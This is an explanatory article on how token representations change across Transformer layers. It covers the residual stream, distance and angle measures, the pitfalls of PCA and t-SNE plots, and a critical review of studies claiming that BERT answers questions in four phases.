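# How token representations change across the layers of a Transformer: distances, PCA and t-SNE

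## Token representations at each layer, and how to measure and draw them

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, a kind of neural network. A Transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and rewrites that vector at every layer. Small models have a dozen layers, and GPT-3 has 96. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state, or representation. The model uses only the last layer's hidden states directly to make its prediction. Since about 2019, researchers have followed the intermediate states through the layers to learn where a piece of information, such as the fact that two names in a text refer to one person, first appears in the vectors and where it fades.

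Nobody can interpret such a vector by reading its individual numbers. Van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Does BERT Answer Questions?* that a model can transform the vector space freely from layer to layer, and that no position in the space has a known meaning. They therefore used the distances between token vectors as a sign of how the tokens relate, and much later work does the same. Some of this work calculates distances in the full space. Some of it reduces the vectors to two dimensions, plots them and looks for groups. The plots are easier to read than the distances but much more likely to mislead.

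### How a layer changes a token

A model stores one learned vector for each token in its vocabulary and starts by looking up the vector for each token in the text. This vector doesn't encode word order, so *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the Transformer, added a second vector, built from sines and cosines, that encodes the token's position. Google's BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) sums three vectors, which represent the token, its position, and which of two text segments it belongs to. OpenAI's GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to the token vector. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) explains that Meta's LLaMA adds no position vector and instead rotates certain vectors inside its attention step by an amount that depends on position. Two occurrences of "bank"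 therefore start as the same vector in LLaMA, but as slightly different vectors in GPT-2, separated by the difference between their position vectors.

The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between tokens. The layer calculates a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. For each token, it takes the dot product of the token's query with the keys of the tokens it may draw on, turns these products into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Several such "heads" run in parallel, eight in the original model. The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, so context can enter a token's vector only through attention. The network multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets the negative results to zero, and multiplies by another matrix. In the original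 model, this expands the vector from 512 coordinates to 2,048 and then reduces it back to 512.

Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds to it:

new state = old state + attention output + feed-forward output

or, for layer $\ell$,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

where the layer calculates $a_\ell$ from the states of the layer before, and $f_\ell$ from the sum $h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Written out from the bottom, a hidden state is the input vector plus everything that all layers so far have added. Whatever one layer writes stays there until another layer subtracts it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and neurons do just that. One consequence for measurement is that neighbouring layers share most of their terms. A high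 similarity between layer 7 and layer 8 is what the architecture leads one to expect, and it takes a comparison with other layers or other models to make a finding of it.

The formula needs a correction for normalisation, a step that rescales a vector to a standard spread. In the original Transformer and BERT, normalisation comes after each addition, so the saved state is a rescaled version of the sum. GPT-2, LLaMA and most newer models normalise only the copy of the vector that attention or the feed-forward network takes in, so the sum itself is not rescaled and can grow. Ning and colleagues measured this growth on passages from old books, leaving out the first token of each passage. The average length of the hidden states rose gradually through the layers of both GPT-2 and LLaMA, jumped in the last block, and dropped after the final normalisation. Anyone comparing the last layer with the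 one before it therefore has to know whether the software saved the last layer's vector before or after that final normalisation.

Elhage and colleagues also infer from the additive structure that one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. At least in their simplified models, which leave out normalisation, a single coordinate therefore has no special meaning. Rotation preserves distances and angles, which is a good reason to measure those instead.

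### The record of hidden states

Saving every state as a model processes one text produces a block of numbers with three indices: layer, token and coordinate. The usual convention counts the input embedding as layer 0. *StructBERT* (2019), which describes a variant of BERT, writes it as $H^0$ and calculates each later $H^\ell$ from $H^{\ell-1}$. The Hugging Face software library, from which many studies take their data, follows the same convention. According to its *BERT* page, it returns one array for the embedding output and one for each layer, all indexed by text, token and coordinate. The smaller of the two standard BERT models has 12 layers and 768 coordinates, so a sentence of ten tokens produces 13 × 10 × 768 = 99,840 numbers. The larger has 24 layers and 1,024 coordinates.

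A token's layer path (many papers say "trajectory") is the ordered series of its hidden states from the first layer to the last. The hidden states of different tokens at a single layer form a cloud of points.

Papers number layers differently. Ning and colleagues count from zero, so their "block 0" produces layer 1 in the convention above, and van Aken and colleagues label the last of twelve BERT layers as number 11. Some studies also save more than one vector per token at each layer. Ning and colleagues saved vectors at six places in each block, including the outputs of attention and of the feed-forward network before they are added to the stream. Those outputs are updates, not states, and the distance between two updates measures something different from the distance between two states.

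The information a token's vector can hold depends on which tokens it can attend to. In BERT, attention runs in both directions, so every token can attend to the whole text from the first layer on. In GPT-type models, a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before turning scores into weights. Changing the last word of a sentence therefore leaves the hidden states of all earlier tokens unchanged at every layer of GPT-2, but may change all of them in BERT.

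### Which tokens to sample

A study rarely uses the whole record. It picks some of the tokens, and the choice settles what the result can be about.

Comparing all the tokens of one text shows how its parts relate to each other, for example whether the words of a question lie near the sentence that answers it. Van Aken and colleagues did this with one question and its passage at a time. Because each picture covers only one text, a pattern is evidence about the model only if it recurs across many texts, and somebody has to count how often it does.

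Comparing many occurrences of one word shows how context affects its representation. Since the word is the same each time, any differences between the vectors that aren't due to position must come from the other tokens. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) gathers 1,000 occurrences of each word it examines, finds the nearest neighbours of each occurrence at every layer, and calculates the percentage of those neighbours that share some property with it. This calculation uses the full representation space and doesn't require a plot.

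For GPT-type models, researchers often keep only the last token's representation from each prompt and compare these across many prompts. The last token is the only one whose representation can draw on the entire prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next word. This works for questions about whole inputs, such as whether true and false statements end up in different regions, but it doesn't show how the representations of earlier tokens change.

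Averaging over all tokens of a prompt also gives one vector per text and puts less weight on the final word, but it mixes function words, names and punctuation and dilutes information that only a few tokens carry. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists the last token, the first token and the mean among its settings for summarising a text. The first token makes sense for BERT, which puts a special classification token in front of every text, though Devlin and colleagues warn that its vector is not a meaningful summary of the sentence until the model is fine-tuned on a task. In GPT-2, the first token's vector can't summarise the text because it contains no information from later tokens.

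Recorded representations can be averaged over any index. Ning and colleagues collected 128 passages of 1,024 tokens each for GPT-2. Averaging over passages removed the content of individual texts and kept the differences between positions and between layers. Averaging over positions removed the word order instead. In both cases, each plotted point is a mean rather than the representation of an actual token.

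Studies of GPT models often leave out the first token of a text, so it is worth checking each study for this omission. Van Aken and colleagues found that this token stood apart from all the others at almost every layer of GPT-2. Their plots showed one isolated point and a clump of all the rest, so they masked the token. Ning and colleagues traced the effect in GPT-2 and LLaMA to the extreme length of the token's vector in the middle layers, and they often left it out as well.

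### Distance and angle

We can use the sample to compare a token with itself at another layer, two tokens at the same layer, or one whole cloud of points with another.

Comparing one token at two layers measures how much the layers in between changed it. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024) does this for every pair of layers $\ell$ and $\ell+n$, averaged over 10,000 samples of web text. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) records three angles for each token in 4,800 documents: between its states at consecutive layers, between its state at each layer and its final state, and between the updates made by consecutive layers. The angle between updates shows whether the token's path keeps going in the same direction or keeps turning, which the angle between consecutive states cannot show.

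Comparing two tokens at one layer measures how that layer arranges the text. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) calculates the angular distance between every pair of tokens in a set at each layer, and correlates it with how much the model's predictions at those two tokens differ. The study repeats the measurement on shuffled text as a control. There, angular distance had no consistent relation to the difference in predictions, so the relation in ordered text cannot come from the identity of the tokens alone.

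Comparing two clouds shows whether two layers, or two models, arrange the same inputs similarly. Both clouds must come from the same inputs. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) describes the common method, which is to map both clouds into a space where they are comparable and then measure the distance between them. Canonical correlation, used later to compare three differently trained models, is one such measure.

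For the first two comparisons, three formulas cover most of the literature. For vectors $u$ and $v$, the Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between their tips:

$$d(u,v) = \sqrt{\sum_j (u_j - v_j)^2}$$

Cosine similarity depends on direction only:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Angular distance turns the cosine back into an angle and divides by 180 degrees:

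$$d_\theta(u,v) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}\right)$$

which gives 0, 0.5 and 1 for the same three cases.

These measures can disagree about the same two tokens. Take a made-up model with two coordinates and two layers:

| Layer | Token A | Token B | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.50 |
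| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 1.41 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | (6, 3) | (5, 4) | 1.41 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The Euclidean distance between A and B stays the same across the layers, while their cosine similarity rises from 0 to nearly 1. Both measurements are correct. Layer 1 added (1, 1) to both tokens and layer 2 added (4, 2) to both. Adding the same vector to two points cannot change the distance between them, but here it makes both vectors longer and turns them towards a common direction. The identity $\|u-v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u \cdot v$ relates the distance to the dot product. At layer 2 it gives 45 + 41 − 84 = 2, a small difference between large numbers. Someone who reports only the rise in cosine might conclude that the model has come to treat A and B as similar, even though the difference between their vectors hasn't changed.

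From layer 1 to layer 2, A goes from (2, 1) to (6, 3), becoming three times as long but keeping the same direction. The angular distance between these two vectors is therefore 0, although the Euclidean distance is 4.47. B received the same addition and turned by 0.14. *Group-SAE* (2024) explains an angular distance of 0 as "equal activations", but it guarantees only equal direction. *DepthBench* (2026), which compares newer ways of connecting layers, also treats a smaller angular distance as less change in the representation.

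This reading can be defended, because a layer that normalises its input removes most of the effect of length, so a vector that has only grown gives the next layer much the same input. But length also affects how far later updates can turn a vector. Adding a vector of length 1 at a right angle to a state of length 1 gives an angular distance of 0.25, while adding it to a state of length 10 gives 0.03. Since states in GPT-2 and LLaMA lengthen with depth, a deep layer has to add a longer update than an early one to produce the same angle. Small angles late in a model may therefore come from small updates or from ordinary updates to long vectors, and distinguishing the two requires measuring the lengths.

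### Drawing the points: PCA and t-SNE

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects a cloud of points onto the flat surface that keeps as much of their spread as possible. It takes five steps.

1. Calculate the mean of all the points and subtract it from each, so that the cloud is centred on zero.
2. Form the covariance matrix, which records for each pair of coordinates how far they vary together. With 768 coordinates it has 768 rows and 768 columns.
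3. Find the eigenvectors of this matrix. They are directions at right angles to one another, and the eigenvalue of each equals the variance of the cloud along it.
4. Take the two directions with the largest eigenvalues and project every point onto them. The two results are the point's place in the picture.
5. Divide the sum of those two eigenvalues by the sum of all of them. This is the share of variance that the picture keeps.

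PCA has no settings to tune and gives the same answer every time, apart from signs. Ning and colleagues say its main assumption is that the directions of large variance are the meaningful ones, which can fail. They also skip the centring to keep the origin in place, so their first axis can partly reflect where the mean lies. The share of variance is worth checking in every paper that reports it, because a picture with 15% of the variance can place two tokens side by side that are far apart in the other 766 directions. This share also depends on the number of points. Twenty tokens, once centred, span at most 19 directions, so two axes keep a larger share for a short text than for a long one, even when the vectors are random.

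T-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton published in 2008, gives up on preserving spread and tries to keep neighbours together. It first converts distances in the full space into probabilities. For a point $x_i$, the probability of picking $x_j$ as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

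The user chooses a number called the perplexity, often between 5 and 50, which sets the effective number of neighbours for each point. With a perplexity of 30, the program adjusts each width $\sigma_i$ until the probabilities $p_{j|i}$ are about as spread out as they would be over 30 equally likely neighbours. The width is therefore smaller in crowded regions than in sparse ones. The program then averages $p_{j|i}$ and $p_{i|j}$ and divides by the number of points to get one probability $p_{ij}$ per pair.

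Next it scatters the points in the plane, usually at random, and calculates probabilities for the picture with a different curve:

$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}}$$

This curve has heavy tails, meaning it falls off much more slowly than the first one. At distance 3, with a width of 1, the first curve has dropped to 0.011 and the second only to 0.1. For the second to reach 0.011, a pair must be about 9.4 apart in the picture (ignoring the denominators). This pushes moderately distant points far apart and makes room for the close ones, which need it because a plane has far less space around a point than a 768-dimensional cloud does.

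Finally, the program shifts the points in many small steps to lower the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, $\sum p_{ij} \log (p_{ij}/q_{ij})$. A pair with a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$ raises the divergence much more than the reverse, so the method is better at keeping neighbours close than at keeping distant points the right distance apart. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* (2023) reports that parts of speech such as nouns, verbs and adjectives formed separate groups after more than 10,000 such steps on vectors of 128 coordinates. One can conclude from such a picture that many verbs have other verbs as neighbours, but the size of each group and the width of the gap between them carry almost no information. PCA also distorts the data, in a different way, as the pictures of GPT-2 and LLaMA show later.

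A newer method, UMAP, links each point to its nearest neighbours in a graph, then arranges the points in the plane to preserve that graph. Ning and colleagues prefer it to t-SNE because they think it keeps more of the large-scale arrangement, but it also has settings to tune and gives a different picture on each run.

### Finding groups and testing for information

People see groups in almost any scatter plot, so researchers like to check for them with a second method that doesn't rely on the picture, usually k-means. The user chooses a number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre by Euclidean distance, moves each centre to the mean of its assigned points, and repeats both steps until no point changes group. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between points and their centres or leaves it unchanged. The result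 can depend on where the centres start, so a variant called k-means++ spreads out the starting centres.

K-means can run on all 768 coordinates, so it can be used to check a two-dimensional picture, but the check is limited because k-means returns exactly k groups from any data, even a shapeless cloud. Van Aken and colleagues used it to confirm the clusters they saw in PCA, setting k at each layer to the number of clusters they had seen. The agreement they report shows that the groups in the picture are not an accident of the projection. It does not show whether the tokens fall into that many groups, or into groups at all. Running k-means on random vectors of the same size would have helped answer that. A failed clustering is just as hard to interpret. In *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer*, k-means++ found no clear part-of-speech clusters in the states after attention until the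 input changed from single tokens to pairs of consecutive tokens.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the hidden states of one layer to predict a label they already have, such as whether a token names a person or a place. The model stays frozen during this training. If the probe does well on new examples, that layer's states carry the information in a form the probe can extract, but the model may not use it.

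### Why refitted pictures do not line up

Papers often print a row of pictures, one per layer. Whether readers can follow the row like frames of a film depends on how the projection was fitted. *VisBERT* (van Aken, Winter and colleagues, 2020), an interactive tool with a slider for the layers, fits a new PCA for each text and each layer so that it can handle new texts on the fly. *VL-InterpreT* (2022), a similar tool for models that combine images and text, makes separate t-SNE spaces for the different layers.

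Fitting PCA separately at each layer can hide movement, as the two made-up tokens show. With one axis kept at layer 0, centring removes the midpoint of A and B and leaves only the line between them, so A lands at 0.71 and B at −0.71. Separate fits at layers 1 and 2 give the same coordinates, so the pictures show no movement even though the midpoint has travelled 5.83 units. Which token appears on which side is also arbitrary, because the opposite of an eigenvector is also an eigenvector and the program may return either one. A could appear on the right at layer 1 and on the left at layer 2 without having moved.

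The problem is worse with 768 coordinates, because the two directions of greatest variance at layer 5 may be unrelated to those at layer 6, in which case left and right mean something different in each picture. Refitting t-SNE also introduces a random starting layout. The divergence t-SNE minimizes depends on the picture only through the distances between its points, so rotating or mirroring the picture doesn't change it, and two runs on the same layer can put the verbs in opposite corners.

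A shared projection avoids this because it is fitted once, to the states of several layers together. For all six points of the example, the first PCA axis points along (0.88, 0.48) and keeps 93% of the variance. On this axis, A goes from −2.19 to −0.84 to 3.63, and B from −2.59 to −1.24 to 3.23, so their common drift is easy to see. But the gap between the tokens shrinks from its true 1.41 to 0.40, because the drift is much larger and mostly determines the direction of the axis. Ning and colleagues ran into the same problem with real models, where the long vectors of the late layers obscured the other layers. They scaled all states to length 1 before fitting a single PCA to all layers together, which made the other layers visible but removed all information about length.

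A plot refitted at each layer can show how that layer's tokens group, while a plot with shared axes can show how the whole cloud of tokens moves across layers but often hides the groups. A row of refitted plots is the wrong evidence for a statement such as "the answer token moves away from the rest between layers 8 and 10", however clear it looks. The distances can be calculated in the full space with one line of code.

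## How BERT answers a question: clusters of tokens, layer by layer

Van Aken and colleagues drew a refitted plot for each layer to find out whether BERT answers a question in steps. Older question-answering systems were designed to work in steps, with one program to find the names in a text, another to work out which mentions refer to the same thing, and another to pick the relevant sentences. BERT is a stack of identically built layers without such separate programs, so they looked for the steps in how token representations group and regroup.

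The models answer by pointing. The input is a question and a passage, the answer is a stretch of the passage, and a small output layer on top of BERT scores every token as the possible start or end of the answer. The probability that the answer starts at token $i$ is

$$p_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{\exp(w \cdot h_i)}{\sum_k \exp(w \cdot h_k)}$$

where $h_i$ is the token's state after the last layer and $w$ is a vector that the model learns in training. A second vector does the same for the end.

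BERT learns to answer questions through fine-tuning, a second round of training on example questions. Van Aken and colleagues used three datasets. SQuAD has 100,000 questions on Wikipedia passages, and most ask for something that appears in the passage in slightly different words. HotpotQA has 112,000 questions that require facts from several places in a long text. bAbI has 20 artificial tasks with a vocabulary of 230 words. The fine-tuned models scored 87.9 on SQuAD and 93.4 on bAbI. On HotpotQA with distracting text, they scored only 56.8, compared with 66.0 for an older baseline, so the HotpotQA plots come from a model that often fails at the task.

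### The plots and the tool

The researchers picked test questions at random, some that the model had answered correctly and some that it hadn't, and saved the vector of every token at every layer. They tried PCA, t-SNE and independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions instead of directions of large spread, and kept PCA because its plots had the most distinct clusters. Their paper mistakenly says that BERT-base's vectors have 512 coordinates. The released model's vectors have 768, the number van Aken and colleagues give a year later in their description of VisBERT.

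The interactive tool VisBERT uses colours to mark the tokens of the question, the predicted answer, the supporting facts (the sentences needed to answer the question) and the rest. Above the plot, it shows an estimate of which of four phases the layer belongs to. This label is useful for teaching but makes VisBERT a poor way to check whether the phases exist, because users can read the label before they look at the dots.

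### Two questions, four phases

Two samples illustrate the phases. The SQuAD question is "What is a common punishment in the UK and Ireland?", and the passage opens by listing countries whose schools commonly use detention. The bAbI question is "What is Emily afraid of?" Its passage has eight short sentences, four about which animals fear which others and four about what animal each character is. The answer, cats, requires both "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of cats."

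In the early layers, tokens cluster by topic. In the SQuAD sample, words related to school form one cluster and words related to countries form another, much as they would in Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector.

In the middle layers, tokens cluster by how they relate to each other in this particular text. "Detention", "schools", "countries" and the names of the countries form one cluster, although they share no topic. In the other sample, "Emily" clusters with "wolf" and "wolves".

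In the third phase, which VisBERT places in the third quarter of the layers, the question's tokens move to the same area as the supporting facts. The Emily question ends up beside "Wolves are afraid of cats", the sentence that contains the answer.

In the last layers, most of these clusters dissolve. "Detention" and "cats" sit apart from the rest, sometimes with other candidate answers, and the remaining tokens form one or more uniform clumps. Van Aken and colleagues stress that the phases overlap, and that in some samples BERT matches the question to the fact in lower layers.

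### Other explanations for the clusters

Van Aken and colleagues call the two samples representative and report finding the phases in all three datasets, but they don't count how many questions went through all four phases. They chose PCA because its clusters were clear, and they used the PCA plots to set the number of k-means clusters, so neither step could easily have produced evidence against the phases.

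In the SQuAD sample, word overlap may be a simpler explanation for the third phase. The question shares "common", "UK", "Ireland" and (in the plural) "punishment" with the supporting sentence. Van Aken and colleagues also found that tokens at layer 7 of a SQuAD model cluster by sentence. If a sentence's tokens stay together, a few shared words could bring the question close to all of them without any search for the relevant fact. The Emily sample is better evidence of such a search, because "afraid of" occurs in four of the sentences and the question joined only one of them. To distinguish the two explanations, one could compare distances in the full space between the question and relevant or irrelevant sentences with equal word overlap.

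They attribute the clustering by sentence to the position vector in BERT's input, which would mean the vector still has an effect in late layers. This can't be the full explanation if the clusters break cleanly at full stops, because the last word of one sentence is as close in position to the first word of the next as to the word before it. Attention between words of the same sentence could produce the same clusters.

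The formula for $p_{\text{start}}$ nearly guarantees the fourth phase. The model can give "detention" a high start probability only if $w \cdot h$ is much larger for that token than for all others, so fine-tuning pushes the answer's final state away from the rest in at least one direction. The formula doesn't determine how many layers earlier the separation begins.

A plot of GPT-2's last layer for the Emily question, with the first token masked, partly resembles BERT's. The question and its supporting facts stand apart from the other tokens, but so does the irrelevant "Sheep are afraid of wolves", and the answer token, "cats", stays with its sentence. Van Aken and colleagues take this as a sign that their findings extend beyond BERT. However, a token in GPT-2 can draw only on earlier tokens, and "Emily is a wolf" comes five sentences after "Wolves are afraid of cats". The states of the earlier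 sentence cannot contain the fact that makes it relevant, so something else must have set it apart. This may be position, because the sentences about wolves and sheep open the passage. This GPT-2 model also scored 99.9 on bAbI, better than BERT, without separating the answer token.

### What the probes add

The probes don't depend on a projection. For each layer, van Aken and colleagues pooled the states of the relevant tokens, such as two mentions of a person, and trained a two-layer network to predict a label from them. They did this for five kinds of information:

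- the category of a named entity (18 categories)
- whether two mentions refer to the same thing (coreference)
- the relation between two entities
- the type of a question, for example whether it asks for a person or a number
- whether a sentence is a supporting fact for a question.

The scores appear as curves and heat maps, which show the order of the peaks more reliably than exact layer numbers. Named entities peaked first, followed by coreference and relations in later layers and supporting facts in the last ones. Results for question type depended on the dataset. From layer 5 onwards, the SQuAD model did better than BERT without fine-tuning. The bAbI model lost some information about question type, presumably because bAbI's rigid sentences make the answer candidates easy to identify without it.

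Consistent with the second phase, information about entities and their relations does build up through the layers. But this also happens in BERT without fine-tuning, so it is not a step the model takes specifically to answer a question. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) had already found this order in pre-trained BERT, with parts of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference.

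The supporting-fact probe provides evidence about the third phase, but the strength of that evidence depends on the dataset. On SQuAD, van Aken and colleagues defined the supporting fact as the sentence that contains the answer, so a probe could succeed by detecting the answer token, which is the fourth phase. On bAbI, "Emily is a wolf" counts as a supporting fact although it doesn't contain the answer, so the rising scores there are real evidence that BERT distinguishes relevant sentences. On HotpotQA, the probe never became accurate, and in the first five layers it predicted only the more frequent label. No probe tested whether question tokens move towards the facts. The evidence for that movement, and for the topical clusters of the first phase, comes from plots.

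The study also lacks a control for what a probe can learn by itself. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, supply one for three of the five tasks. They ran similar probes on the input embeddings alone and on a BERT with random weights. The scores are F1, a measure of accuracy that runs here from 0 to 100:

| Probe | BERT | Fine-tuned on SQuAD | Input embeddings only | Random weights |
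|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 96.2 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 86.2 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | 94.9 | 89.9 | 89.6 |
| Relations | 79.5 | 79.1 | 58.8 | 39.0 |

A coreference score of nearly 90 is possible without any trained layers, so only the last few points reflect what BERT has learned. For relations, training makes a difference of 40 points.

Other researchers dispute what the peaks mean. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) probed a Dutch and a multilingual BERT. It found roughly the familiar order, but also that information is spread over many more layers than the peak suggests. In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the earlier probes and found no conclusive support for a separation by layer. Using their own probe, which also accounts for token positions, training rounds and random seeds, they found stronger regularities than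 layer depth.

### Where fine-tuning changes the layers

Van Aken and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning barely affects BERT's general language abilities, except in the last layers of the HotpotQA model. Merchant and colleagues note that this work made only a limited comparison with pre-trained BERT, and they compared the models in the full representation space. They calculated the cosine similarities between pairs of tokens in a sample of 5,000 in both the fine-tuned and original models, then correlated the two sets. The SQuAD model resembled the original through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Its score also fell significantly when they allowed only the top three layers or fewer to change during fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) uses a similar correlation and reports values above 0.5 even for the higher layers.

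This evidence suggests that the first two phases, if they exist, are mostly BERT's ordinary processing of any text, and that the last two come from training on questions. It doesn't suggest that the task needs four phases spread over twelve layers, because Merchant and colleagues got nearly the full SQuAD score from a BERT cut down to five layers.

Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) ran the closest independent check of the phases in *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*. They fine-tuned BERT-base on SQuAD and on DuoRC, a dataset with longer passages, and used integrated gradients to estimate how much each passage word contributes to the prediction at each layer. The method scales a word's vector up from zero in 50 steps and adds up how strongly the prediction responds. Among the five most important words per layer on SQuAD, the share of answer words rose from 27%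 at the first layer to 35% at the last, while the share of passage words that also occur in the question fell from 23% to 12%. The same two trends appeared on DuoRC.

Ramnath and colleagues also made t-SNE plots for one SQuAD question, about how many times the Broncos had appeared in the Super Bowl. Similar words lay together at layer 0, question and passage words mixed at layer 4, and the answer, "eight", was separate from the other words by layer 9. These results agree with those of van Aken and colleagues. But in the later layers the question words moved away from both the answer and its supporting words, whereas a VisBERT plot of a SQuAD sample at layer 10 shows the question and supporting fact in one cluster. Each result comes from a single question, and the projections differ, so the conflict remains unresolved. The gradients don't resolve it either, since a word can matter to the prediction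 without lying near the question.

*How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) masks hidden states in BERT-large to find which ones its answer depends on. The answer depended more on the question's states than on the passage's, and did so deeper into the network. After layer 9 of 24, more than half of all states were unnecessary. The question evidently remains in use for many layers, regardless of where its tokens appear in a plot.

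### Question first, answer later: evidence from newer models

GPT-type models generate an answer after the last token of the prompt instead of selecting a span of text, so later work mostly follows that one token. To test for stages, Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, copied the last token's state at a middle layer from a prompt asking for the city in a story into a run on another prompt, which asked a different question about a story set in Paris. The model answered "Paris". The copied state thus carried the request but not yet the answer, which the later layers retrieved from the new story. Across 18 models and a range of retrieval tasks, the intervention preserved at least 70% of the original probability of the correct answer in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task.

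In *Understanding LLMs' Cross-Lingual Context Retrieval*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar order in LLaMA models that answer questions in various languages about an English passage. They estimated the depth by which each token had made 95% of its contribution to the output. This was around 0.4 of the network's depth for question tokens and around 0.7 for passage tokens. Retrieving the answer seems to involve few components. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) replaced the outputs of four or five attention layers, or about ten heads, with outputs from a corrupted prompt, and the average probability of the answer fell below 5%.

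These interventions give a two-stage account much better support than the four phases had. But they concern the last token and don't show that the passage's tokens form the clusters in van Aken and colleagues' plots.

Clusters can also be found without a picture. Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024), in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, collected the last token's state for 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects and looked for peaks in the density of points in the full space. Their algorithm merges peaks that a statistical test can't distinguish, so the number of clusters doesn't have to be chosen by eye. In the early layers of Llama3-8b, the clusters matched the subjects with a score of 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. In the second half of the layers there were fewer clusters, and in fine-tuned models they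 followed the answer letter. This shift from topic to answer resembles the first and last phases of BERT, though each point here represents a whole question rather than a token. The score of 0.82 also required five worked examples in the prompt, and without them the score stayed below 0.27.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that the model finds the relevant fact by its place in the order of facts in the passage. In this account, the question moves the last token's state to roughly the sum of two vectors, one for the passage and one for whether the fact is mentioned first, second or third. Later layers then use this state to look up what the passage says at that place. If so, similarity of content between question and fact plays a smaller part in matching them than the third phase suggests.

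### Reading wrong answers from the layers

Van Aken and colleagues hoped the plots would show why a model fails, and they describe two kinds of failure. When BERT is fairly confident in a wrong answer, the phases look normal but centre on the wrong token. In one SQuAD example the model answered "lectures", and the plot of an early layer already showed the question beside the wrong sentence, with the true supporting fact mixed in with the other tokens. When BERT has little confidence, the phases don't appear, and the tokens either stay in one shapeless cloud or keep their topical clusters up to the last layers. According to VisBERT's description, the confident wrong answers are usually of the right type, but the low-confidence ones often are not.

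They did not measure how often someone could predict an error from the plots, or whether the plots improve on the model's own output probabilities, which are already available. The Super Bowl question is a reason to doubt that the plots are useful for this. The passage also contains "four", whose token stayed right beside "eight" in all twelve layers. BERT still chose "eight", and Ramnath and colleagues could not find the layer at which it distinguished the two. The output layer can separate two tokens that differ along only one direction, $w$, and a two-dimensional plot can easily lose that difference.

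*The Shape of Wisdom* (Rana, 2026) uses measurements instead of plots to study newer models answering factual questions. Rana averaged the states of questions that receive the same answer to get a centre for each answer. In every model, the share of questions nearest to their own answer's centre jumped at one layer, between 47% and 71% of the way through the network. Late in the network, moving the state of a wrongly answered question to the right answer's centre corrected 83% to 97% of errors, against 2% to 4% for a random move of equal size. In near misses, where the model fails when it answers freely but picks the right option in multiple choice, the right centre was already among the nearest at the layer of the jump. The closeness of the right centre was more informative than the model's confidence and about as informative as the right answer's rank in the final output. But measuring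 it requires knowing the right answer, so it can help explain errors but can't predict them.

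## One word under three training objectives: what each layer changes and keeps

BERT and GPT-2 differ in their training task, training text, vocabulary and direction of attention, so when their plots of a token differ, nobody can tell which of these is responsible. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Elena Voita, Rico Sennrich and Ivan Titov removed most of these differences by training three small Transformers on different tasks, with the same architecture, starting weights and English sentences.

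The translation model turns English into German. Voita and colleagues study only its encoder, which processes the English sentence and passes its top-layer states to a second network that writes the German. The next-word model predicts each word from the top-layer state of the word before it, as GPT-2 does. The masked model restores missing words, as BERT does in training. The training program picks 15% of the tokens for the model to predict, replaces 80% of these with a mask symbol and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% unchanged.

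Each model has six layers and represents each token with 512 coordinates. With everything else equal, a difference between two models' states can come only from the objective or from chance. To measure the effect of chance, Voita and colleagues also trained models with the same objective from different starting weights, and these were much closer together than models with different objectives. The main results come from 5.8 million English-German sentence pairs, and the findings also held for English-French and for training sets of 2.5 to 38 million pairs.

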